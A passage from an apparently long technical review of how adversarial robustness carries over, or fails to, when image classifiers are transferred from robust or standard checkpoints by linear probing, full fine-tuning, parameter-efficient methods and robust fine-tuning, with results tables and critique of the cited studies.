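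Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two robust checkpoints, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They used linear probing to adapt each to CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes). The bound on the loss held in all six cases but was loose, at about 12 to 55 times the observed increase. The condition for individual predictions was also correct but missed many robust cases. With the CIFAR-100 checkpoint, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 test images were robust to the attack, but the theorem guaranteed this for only 13.4%.

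The sensitivity score was more useful as a rough guide to whether robustness would transfer. For the ImageNet checkpoint, it was 1.27 on ImageNet images, 2.75 on Intel Image and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. After linear probing, robust accuracy was 85.3% on Intel Image and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial pretraining had therefore made the features stable on images like those in its training data, but not on all images. A user can compute the score before fine-tuning, without labels.

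The theorems guarantee robustness when the features barely move, but they don't show that a sensitive backbone must produce a fragile classifier. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose a frozen backbone passes on all 10,001 features unchanged. Shifting each feature by 0.06 moves the full list by 0.06 × √10,001, or about 6, well above the limit of 1 in the second theorem. An output layer that uses only the strong feature is still 95% accurate under attack.

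So the theorems don't rule out robust linear probing on a standard checkpoint, although attempts at it have mostly failed. Nern and colleagues tested only adversarially pretrained backbones.

### Adversarial pretraining and in-context learning

A transformer can also adapt to a new task through in-context learning, using labelled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) examines whether robustness from pretraining carries over to new tasks in this setting. It analyses transformers with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax.

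Each task is to separate two Gaussian clouds of points with opposite means. The tasks differ by a random rotation but share underlying means and variances. The transformer receives N labelled demonstrations and then a query. The attacker may change only the query, within an ℓ2 budget.

After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, the transformer's robust error on a new task with N demonstrations approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/N, so it vanishes only as both T and N grow. The proof requires the transformer to have enough layers for the complexity of the data. After standard pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, except in one special case.

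The difference comes from how the best classifiers weight each direction. Suppose direction i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ. The best classifier for clean data gives it a weight proportional to μᵢ/λᵢ. The best classifier under attack gives it a weight proportional to μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget.

For example, let one direction have mean 1 and variance 1, and another have mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The best clean weights are 1 and 10. The second direction gets more weight because its signal, though weak, has very little noise. At an attack budget of about 0.51, τ is 1 and the best robust weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. The clean classifier has 92% clean accuracy and about 1% robust accuracy, while the robust one has 85% and 69%. Training on more clean data would only bring the learned weights closer to 1 and 10.

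In the special case, all the directions that carry signal have the same variance. Adding τ then scales their weights equally, which doesn't change any prediction, so standard pretraining is also optimal under attack. Leaving a worst-case term out of the loss therefore causes harm only when some features in the data are easier for an attacker to exploit than others.

Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations than clean prediction to get within the same fixed distance of the best possible error. Clean prediction needs one, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, the same growth rate that Schmidt and colleagues found for training examples. Adversarial pretraining does not remove the need for these extra demonstrations, and it can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

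Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class image tasks, using classes absent from pretraining. Compared with standard pretraining, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. That 52.8% is only slightly above the roughly 50% robust accuracy that a classifier would get on balanced two-class tasks by always giving the same answer.

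These results favour robust pretraining for users who will adapt a model only with clean demonstrations. They have little bearing on users who can run adversarial training themselves, because the theory assumes no weights change after pretraining. The new tasks are also closely related to the old ones, since they share means and variances before rotation.

### Training the backbone as well

The theorems of Nern and colleagues cover only linear probing, and Kumano's analysis keeps the whole transformer frozen. Full fine-tuning can change the features, so neither analysis establishes how robust a fully fine-tuned model can be.

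Nern and colleagues found that the ImageNet checkpoint had 0% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after linear probing but 63.5% after full fine-tuning. In other cases, such as the CIFAR-100 checkpoint on CIFAR-10, linear probing preserved far more robustness. The sensitivity score computed before fine-tuning did not predict the robustness of the fully fine-tuned models.

There is also a theoretical reason to think fine-tuning could make a standard checkpoint robust. *Feature Purification* (2020) analyses a small network whose inputs each combine a few patterns from a large dictionary. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarizes the result, clean training gives each neuron a large weight on one real pattern, which is robust, and tiny weights on many others. An attacker can exploit all the tiny weights at once, much as in the model with 10,000 weak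 features. Adversarial training removes most of this mixture of other patterns with small, local changes to the weights.

On this account, standard pretraining already learns much of what a robust model needs, and robust fine-tuning only has to remove the mixtures from the learned features. That would support adding robustness downstream. However, the proof concerns a simplified network trained on the same kind of data in both phases. Someone who adapts a public checkpoint usually has a new task and far fewer images, which may be too few to remove the mixtures reliably.

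The starting weights may matter as well. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, which are simplified networks in which each input value has its own chain of weights. Fine-tuning may reuse the pretrained features, refine them, or do both, depending on the scale of the initial weights in different layers. A smaller scale in the earlier layers allows both, which helps when the new task depends on only some of the pretrained features. The analysis suggests that two checkpoints with equally good frozen features could respond differently to full fine-tuning, but it doesn't include an attacker, so it doesn't predict robust accuracy.

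## Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning: what a downstream model inherits

After ordinary fine-tuning, a downstream model can be more or less robust than one trained from scratch, depending on the checkpoint. The results also depend heavily on the attack budget, which in these experiments ranges from 0.5/255, where undefended networks often keep some accuracy, to 8/255, where they usually keep none.

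### Standard checkpoints and training from scratch

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of training a ResNet-18: training from random weights, linear probing (which the paper calls partial fine-tuning) on a standard ImageNet checkpoint, and full fine-tuning of the same checkpoint. The researchers used six photograph datasets and their own dataset of noisy letter images, Alphabet.

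The main attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.5. This must be on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, since on a 0-to-1 scale a change of 0.5 could turn any image grey. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on clean images, under PGD and, where available, under AutoAttack with the same budget.

| Dataset | From scratch | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 / 5.6 | 86.5 / 3.4 | 89.8 / 15.7 / 1.0 |
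| NICO | 81.3 / 53.5 / 13.1 | 91.0 / 10.3 | 94.3 / 28.3 / 5.6 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 56.0 / 3.5 | 88.0 / 8.2 | 92.0 / 27.9 / 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 / 53.6 / 3.5 | 41.9 / 0.1 | 81.3 / 18.6 / 2.5 |
| Food | 74.5 / 28.2 / 2.5 | 58.6 / 0.7 | 78.9 / 22.3 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 57.3 / 18.6 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.3 / 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 / 99.9 / 99.7 | 59.6 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 2.9 / 0.0 |

Because clean accuracy varies so much, Zhang and colleagues also report a decline ratio, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. On Pets, the ratio under PGD is 34% for the network trained from scratch, 96% for the linear probe and 83% for the fully fine-tuned network. Full fine-tuning beats linear probing on every dataset, both on clean images and under PGD, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for anyone starting from a standard checkpoint.

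The AutoAttack figures weaken the comparison with training from scratch. On Flowers, the network trained from scratch scores 56.0% under PGD and 39.3% under PGD with four times the budget, but only 3.5% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. The fine-tuned network scores 11.4% under AutoAttack, which contradicts the researchers' claim that fine-tuned models did worse on every test. On Pets, Cars and Food, the gap shrinks to between 1 and 5 percentage points. The case that pretraining harms robustness is clearest on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where the gap remains wide and the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy.

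Zhang and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models inherit non-robust features from the checkpoint. They tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, fixed patterns that each shift a network's predictions towards a chosen class when added to most images. On Alphabet, the patterns that fooled the network trained from scratch resembled letters, while those that fooled the fine-tuned network looked like noise. A pattern built against the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. On the other datasets, patterns built against the ImageNet checkpoint also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch.

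The decline ratio tended to be higher for datasets that differed more from ImageNet in the checkpoint's feature space. Average accuracy under PGD was higher for larger networks, rising from 16.7% with a ResNet-18 to 29.6% with a WideResNet-101-2.

The pretraining data also affected clean accuracy and robustness on Pets. Pretraining on 50,000 images from ten ImageNet animal classes gave 75.9% clean accuracy and 17.0% accuracy under PGD, while pretraining on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 62.9% and 26.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harder pretraining task pushes a network towards non-robust features, though these comparisons test robustness only with PGD.

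### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

To find when a model becomes fragile, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness during fine-tuning, every 50 steps at first and less often later. The team started from a standard ViT-Base checkpoint, pretrained on 14 million images, and attacked each snapshot with 15 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

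On Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps under four of the seven fine-tuning strategies. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Part of the early rise is unavoidable, because a model with a random output layer gets few images right with or without an attack. The later fall is more informative because clean accuracy stayed high.

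Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features learned from the new data, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute it to features already in the checkpoint. Both could be right, since a model might inherit some non-robust features and then learn more. The accuracy curves can't distinguish between the two sources, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which dataset a feature came from.

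To compare strategies, they plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every snapshot and discarded any that another snapshot beat on both. The remaining snapshots form a Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises. They scored each strategy by the area under its frontier, with the ends extended to the axes. For example, a strategy with a best clean accuracy of 90% and a best robust accuracy of 25% can score at most 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

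| Strategy | Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bias tuning (BitFit) | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
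| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ (learned scaling factors) | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that bias tuning suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. Their results support the first claim better. Bias tuning is 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter is above the average by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, but it leads bias tuning by only 0.01 on each of these three. Bias tuning ranks first or second on all five datasets. The paper's text swaps the percentages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also those for Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs.

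The score also counts snapshots from the middle of training. A user who always trains to the end gets only the final snapshot, which may have lost most of the robustness that produced the strategy's score.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two percentage points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last ten points of clean accuracy gained. Li and colleagues suggest that telling 200 bird species apart depends on fine details that an attacker can easily disturb, whereas CIFAR-10's ten classes all appear in the pretraining data. In separate tests, accuracy under distribution shift showed no such trade-off and broadly followed clean accuracy.

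Li and colleagues used only PGD because they considered it reliable for undefended models. The Flowers result suggests it isn't, so the true figures may be well below 25% and 10%. The study also included no adversarially trained checkpoints, so it shows how a standard checkpoint's slight resistance to very small attacks changes during fine-tuning but not how quickly robustness from adversarial pretraining fades.

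### What survives from a robust checkpoint

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. They reset its last few blocks of layers and retrained them on clean CIFAR-10 images. Retraining only the end of the network slightly increased robust accuracy, but retraining more of its 17 blocks caused a sudden drop. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the features, not the output layer.

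They then froze the whole backbone and trained a new output layer on a different dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Transfer | Budget | Standard checkpoint | Robust checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1 / 0.0 | 72.1 / 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.7 / 0.0 | 41.6 / 11.6 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 88.3 / 22.7 |
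| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8 / 0.1 | 68.9 / 15.2 |

The robust ImageNet checkpoint had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of that robustness. The classifier's robust accuracy was still less than half of the 53.1% that a similar network reached when Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained it on CIFAR-10. Transfer worked better between similar tasks. A backbone trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes gave 25.2% robust accuracy on those classes and 15.9% on the other half.

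At this budget, full fine-tuning, which let the CIFAR-100 backbone change nearly freely, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.1% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.6%. Using 100-step PGD, *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that training a few of the last layers raised both clean and robust accuracy, because the output layer alone had fitted the new task poorly. Training more layers continued to raise clean accuracy but quickly made robustness negligible.

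Robustness survived full fine-tuning when tested against a much smaller attack. Zhang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned a robust ImageNet checkpoint on clean data, then attacked the resulting models with PGD at 0.5/255. Accuracy under attack was 66.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on Pets, compared with 1.3% and 15.7% for models fine-tuned from the standard checkpoint. Shafahi and colleagues measured only 0.6%, probably in large part because their attack allowed perturbations sixteen times larger, though the networks and pretraining data also differed.

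Hua and colleagues measure the same kind of inheritance in their clean fine-tuning runs. Developers of some vision-language models rely on this inheritance when they build on robust image encoders.

### Better clean transfer

Robust checkpoints can also improve clean accuracy on new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and standard ImageNet checkpoints on 12 classification tasks. With linear probing, the best robust checkpoint reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on CIFAR-100, against 81.3% and 60.1% for the best standard one. On Pets, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Full fine-tuning reduced most of the gains to about one point or less, and the robust checkpoint did slightly worse on Flowers and Pets. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports broadly similar conclusions.

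These accuracies are for unmodified images, so they don't show whether the downstream models resist attacks. Salman and colleagues also chose the pretraining budget that gave the best clean accuracy on each task. That ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. A checkpoint chosen this way may have little robustness to begin with, and full fine-tuning may erase some of it.

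A robustly pretrained checkpoint can have lower ImageNet accuracy than a standard one and still give equal or better accuracy on a new task. Shafahi and colleagues instead saw a small drop on CIFAR-10, from 90.5% to 88.3%, but they used one fixed perturbation budget and did not choose it for clean transfer.

### Feature distortion

Why should training more weights remove robustness that the new task doesn't require the model to lose? The usual explanation is feature distortion, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed in linear networks. Suppose the backbone multiplies an input x by a matrix B, and the output layer multiplies the result by a vector v. For squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

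$$\nabla_B L = 2\left( v^\top B x - y \right) v x^\top$$

Each update changes the backbone B only in the direction of the training input x. Features in directions absent from the training data stay as they were, while the output layer changes to suit the updated features. The output layer may then no longer suit the features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the pretrained features are good and the test data differ enough from the training data, full fine-tuning makes larger errors on the test data than linear probing. Training the output layer first can reduce the problem, because the backbone then needs to change less.

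Their theorem concerns distribution shift, but the idea extends naturally to attacks. The ordinary loss doesn't reward stable features, so updates that improve clean accuracy can make a robust backbone's features less stable. This can happen more easily when more weights are trained.

Shafahi and colleagues provide the most direct support. During full fine-tuning, they added a penalty for moving the features z(x) away from the robust checkpoint's original features z₀(x):

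$$L + \lambda \left\| z(x) - z_0(x) \right\|_2$$

With λ = 0.001, the CIFAR-10 model had 86.2% clean and 4.7% robust accuracy; with λ = 0.005, it had 79.4% and 17.6%. Freezing the backbone had given 72.1% and 17.7%, so the stronger penalty kept the inherited robustness and gained seven points of clean accuracy. The penalty limited changes to the features only on clean images, but this was enough to preserve accuracy under PGD. The experiment doesn't identify which weight changes reduce robustness, and the evidence comes from small CIFAR images.

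Direct measurements of distortion give less consistent results. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, fine-tuned standard checkpoints and measured how similar the features stayed to the originals, on a scale where 1 means no distortion. They used ten-step PGD with a budget of about 2/255.

| Dataset | Feature similarity after full fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, linear probing | Robust accuracy, full fine-tuning |
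|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| DomainNet sketches | 0.61 | 17.7% | 41.6% |
| Living17 (animals) | 0.78 | 23.5% | 15.6% |

Full fine-tuning distorted the features on all three datasets, but robust accuracy fell only on Living17. On the sketches, robust accuracy more than doubled, even though clean accuracy dropped from 89.1% to 76.1%. These results don't refute the distortion explanation for robust checkpoints, because a standard backbone has little robustness to lose, but they do show that distortion isn't always harmful. The areas that Li and colleagues report are consistent with this. Linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged, but its area is smaller than that of full fine-tuning on all five datasets.

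Li and colleagues also argue formally that training more weights makes a model more fragile, but their argument contains an error. Their classifier averages d weak features, and fine-tuning adds a second copy of the weight on k of them. They treat the noise in the second copy as independent, although it comes from the same features. In this setup, full fine-tuning (k = d) doubles every weight, which doubles the classifier's score but changes none of its predictions. Because of the error, their formula implies instead that full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy using weaker features.

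## Experiments with robust fine-tuning: whether a robust checkpoint is needed

Robust fine-tuning trains the downstream model against an attacker, so a standard checkpoint's lack of robustness need not carry over to the new task. Up to 2024, most researchers who tested this concluded that good results still require a robust checkpoint. In *TWINS* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that much of the trouble with standard checkpoints comes from how people fine-tune them.

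### Gains from adversarial pretraining

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) provided early evidence in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially pretrained a WideResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs (passes over the training set). The network reached 57.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for a network adversarially trained from random weights for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Pretraining barely changed clean accuracy.

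Overlap between the datasets explains little of this gain. When the researchers removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. Adversarially training only the output layer, with the backbone frozen, gave robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than full adversarial training from random weights.

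However, the baseline had no pretraining, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of adversarial pretraining from that of seeing more images. Hendrycks and colleagues' only remark about standard checkpoints is that pretraining without an adversary "does not provide substantial robustness", and they give no figures.

Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from random weights, a standard ImageNet checkpoint and a robust one, for 60 epochs with a constant perturbation budget of 8/255. Each table cell shows clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent.

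| Starting weights | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0 / 31.8 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 3.6 |
| Standard checkpoint | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| Robust checkpoint | 75.9 / 48.4 | 65.7 / 26.6 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robust checkpoint does better in every comparison, by 6 to 9 points of robust accuracy and 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy. But "indispensable" is a strong word for it, since the standard checkpoint still reaches 67% to 82% of its robust accuracy. On the bird dataset, the standard checkpoint's robust accuracy is five times that of random weights.

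### Methods built for robust checkpoints

After choosing robust checkpoints, Liu and colleagues looked for ways to preserve more of the checkpoints' robustness during fine-tuning. They first tried the kind of penalty that had worked for Shafahi and colleagues in ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps the features close to the original ones. Combined with adversarial training, it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. They suspect that the penalty was too strong and interfered with learning the new task.

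The paper's own method, TWINS, preserves much less of the checkpoint. A ResNet contains batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network using a mean and a standard deviation. TWINS runs two copies of the network that share all other weights. The first copy normalizes with the statistics saved from adversarial pretraining, and the second uses those of the current batch. Each copy processes half of the adversarial examples in a batch, but only the second makes predictions after training. Averaged over five datasets, TWINS improved on plain adversarial fine-tuning by 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing the saved statistics with zeros and ones lowered both accuracies, which suggests that the statistics hold useful information from pretraining.

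*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) found a different problem, in the gradients. A fine-tuning loss like TRADES combines a clean term and an adversarial term, and both update the backbone. The gradients of the two terms had very low cosine similarity, so a step that reduced one loss did little to reduce the other and sometimes increased it.

AutoLoRa therefore gives the clean term its own weights. If θ stands for the backbone and output weights, BA for a low-rank addition to the backbone, and x̃ for the attacked image, the loss is

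$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_{\theta+BA}(x), y) + (1-\lambda_1) L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda_2 \,\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), f_{\theta+BA}(x)\right)$$

Within the backbone, the first term updates only the low-rank branch. The second trains the backbone on attacked images, and the third trains it to bring its predictions on those images closer to the branch's predictions on clean ones. The branch isn't used after training, so it adds no computation when the model makes predictions.

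As clean training accuracy rises, the weight λ₁ falls and λ₂ grows, so the clean task dominates at first and the adversarial terms gain weight gradually. The perturbation budget stays the same throughout. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments from robust ResNets. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Xu's group also found that AutoLoRa did worst when it started from a non-robust checkpoint.

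### Six fine-tuning methods on three kinds of checkpoint

All of these studies mainly trained the whole network. Hua and colleagues asked whether parameter-efficient methods also need a robust checkpoint. They adversarially fine-tuned the transformers ViT-Base and Swin-Base with full fine-tuning, linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods. Each run started from a standard or a robust ImageNet checkpoint, and the ViT runs also included a CLIP checkpoint trained on about two billion captioned images. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout, with seven attack steps in training and ten in testing. These are the ViT results, again as clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD.

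| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, standard | Caltech-256, CLIP | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9 / 50.5 | 78.5 / 45.3 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 5.3 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Adapter | 64.2 / 29.1 | 58.7 / 28.5 | 88.2 / 52.6 | 46.2 / 10.9 | 8.0 / 6.6 | 78.1 / 46.5 |
| LoRA | 82.4 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 41.0 | 90.0 / 56.3 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 75.2 / 45.2 |
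| Bias tuning | 56.3 / 31.2 | 55.9 / 32.1 | 88.3 / 52.9 | 41.1 / 16.1 | 8.6 / 5.0 | 77.1 / 47.2 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 68.6 / 31.4 | 40.4 / 24.9 | 88.6 / 54.3 | 36.9 / 9.9 | 7.7 / 4.9 | 75.5 / 46.8 |
| Linear probing | 53.0 / 0.2 | 74.9 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 26.1 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 |

The robust checkpoint was ahead in every comparison, including those with Swin, but the size of its lead varied widely. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the standard ViT came within 1.2 points of the robust one. On Caltech-256, which has far fewer images per class, the standard checkpoint's best result was 25.9%, while linear probing from the robust checkpoint reached 48.2%.

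CLIP's larger dataset did not make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining. Models fully fine-tuned from CLIP were less robust than those fully fine-tuned from the standard ImageNet checkpoint, and on Caltech-256 nearly all the CLIP runs also had very low clean accuracy. Hua and colleagues recommend a smaller robust checkpoint over a larger non-robust one.

Their table shows two kinds of failure. In the first, linear probing on the standard ViT classified about half of the clean images correctly but almost none under attack, and linear probing on Swin also had robust accuracy below 2%. The frozen features suited the task well enough, but adversarial training found no combination of them that withstood an attack. In the second kind, LoRA on Caltech-256 classified only 1% of clean images correctly, so the model had hardly learned the task. A different training procedure might have worked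 better, especially since LoRA from the same checkpoint reached 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### What a robust checkpoint contributes

Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust checkpoints on unmodified data to see how much robustness each method preserved. The Swin results are below, alongside those from adversarial fine-tuning.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, adversarial |
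|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.7 / 0.9 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 87.9 / 0.2 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| Adapter | 98.7 / 4.3 | 90.2 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 3.9 | 80.2 / 52.7 |
| LoRA | 98.5 / 13.5 | 90.0 / 56.9 | 87.2 / 1.5 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Bias tuning | 98.8 / 7.1 | 90.3 / 56.9 | 88.5 / 0.8 | 79.5 / 52.4 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 98.4 / 14.6 | 90.2 / 57.4 | 86.6 / 11.5 | 79.7 / 53.1 |
| Linear probing | 90.3 / 21.9 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 85.0 / 47.1 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

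On Caltech-256, linear probing kept 47.1% robust accuracy without adversarial training, and adversarial training added only seven points. Full fine-tuning on clean data kept just 0.2%, so the researchers attribute about 99% of the fully fine-tuned model's final robustness to adversarial fine-tuning.

That understates the checkpoint's contribution. The same adversarial full fine-tuning reached 34.8% on Caltech-256 when it started from a standard Swin, 14 points less than from the robust Swin. The robust checkpoint evidently made robustness easier to acquire, even though ordinary fine-tuning erased almost all the robustness it provided.

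The inherited part also depends on the pretraining budget, which was 4/255 here. On Stanford Dogs, adversarial linear probing scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 42.5% for full fine-tuning. At 8/255 it fell to 30.9%, behind all four parameter-efficient methods. (Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet has an unusual advantage on it.)

Hua and colleagues then combined the two sources of robustness in a method called robust linear initialization (RoLI). It first trains the output layer adversarially on the frozen robust backbone, then starts adversarial fine-tuning from that layer instead of a random one. The backbone then needs to change less, as it does when ordinary fine-tuning starts from a trained output layer.

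With full fine-tuning, RoLI raised average clean accuracy over five datasets from 76.3% to 84.0% and average accuracy under PGD from 40.0% to 46.3%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from Stanford Dogs, where it rose by nearly 21 points, compared with an average of about 2.6 points on the other four datasets. On Stanford Dogs, the final model has the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack scores as the linear probe it started from, so full fine-tuning apparently changed very little. On the bird dataset, RoLI reduced robust accuracy for all three parameter-efficient methods tested.

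One version of RoLI uses less compute by training the initial output layer on unmodified images. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1% robust accuracy from a random output layer, 52.9% with this version, and 55.4% with standard RoLI. More than half of RoLI's benefit therefore came from starting with an output layer already trained for the task. The lower-compute version doesn't depend on a robust backbone, though Hua and colleagues tested it only on robust ones.

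### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues tested robust fine-tuning from six standard checkpoints. Four were trained on labelled ImageNet images (a ViT, a Swin, a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50), and two were trained as part of CLIP (a ViT and a ConvNeXt). They fully fine-tuned each on aircraft models, car models, bird species, dog breeds and the general objects of Caltech-256. Each run lasted 50 epochs, with seven attack steps per image.

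They call it suboptimal transfer when robust fine-tuning leaves clean accuracy well below what ordinary fine-tuning reaches. In their tests with ViT and Swin, it appeared even at 1/255, where clean accuracy fell by up to 14 points. At 4/255, the smallest drop was 10 points. Some models ended below 5% clean accuracy, which is too low to be useful even without an attacker.

The task mattered more than the backbone. With the usual constant budget of 4/255, the standard Swin reached 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 but only 7.7% on Aircraft, whose classes look similar. On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, it reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy, so a standard checkpoint works well when the classes are few and familiar.

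Suboptimal transfer may result from a delay in learning the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning at 4/255, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and sometime after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues define the delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy passes 5%, and its correlation with the severity of suboptimal transfer was above 90%. They suggest that the adversarial loss distorts the features the task needs, and that the model then has too little time left to learn.

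The correlation between delay and final accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are measured from the same accuracy curve. A model that never passes 5% accuracy has the longest possible delay and, by definition, very low final accuracy. The learning rate also declines during training, so a late start could lower final accuracy partly because the later updates are small. The researchers leave open whether delay is the only cause.

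### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the model learn the task before it meets the full attack. At epoch t, the training budget is α(t) times the target budget, where

$$\alpha(t) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. Suppose the target is 4/255. Until epoch 12, the model trains on unmodified images. At epoch 20, α is 8/25 = 0.32 and the budget is 1.28/255. From epoch 37 onwards, every attack uses the full 4/255. Ngnawé and colleagues chose both values from the worst case, Swin on Aircraft, where ordinary fine-tuning approached its final accuracy at epoch 11 and robust fine-tuning started learning at around epoch 37.

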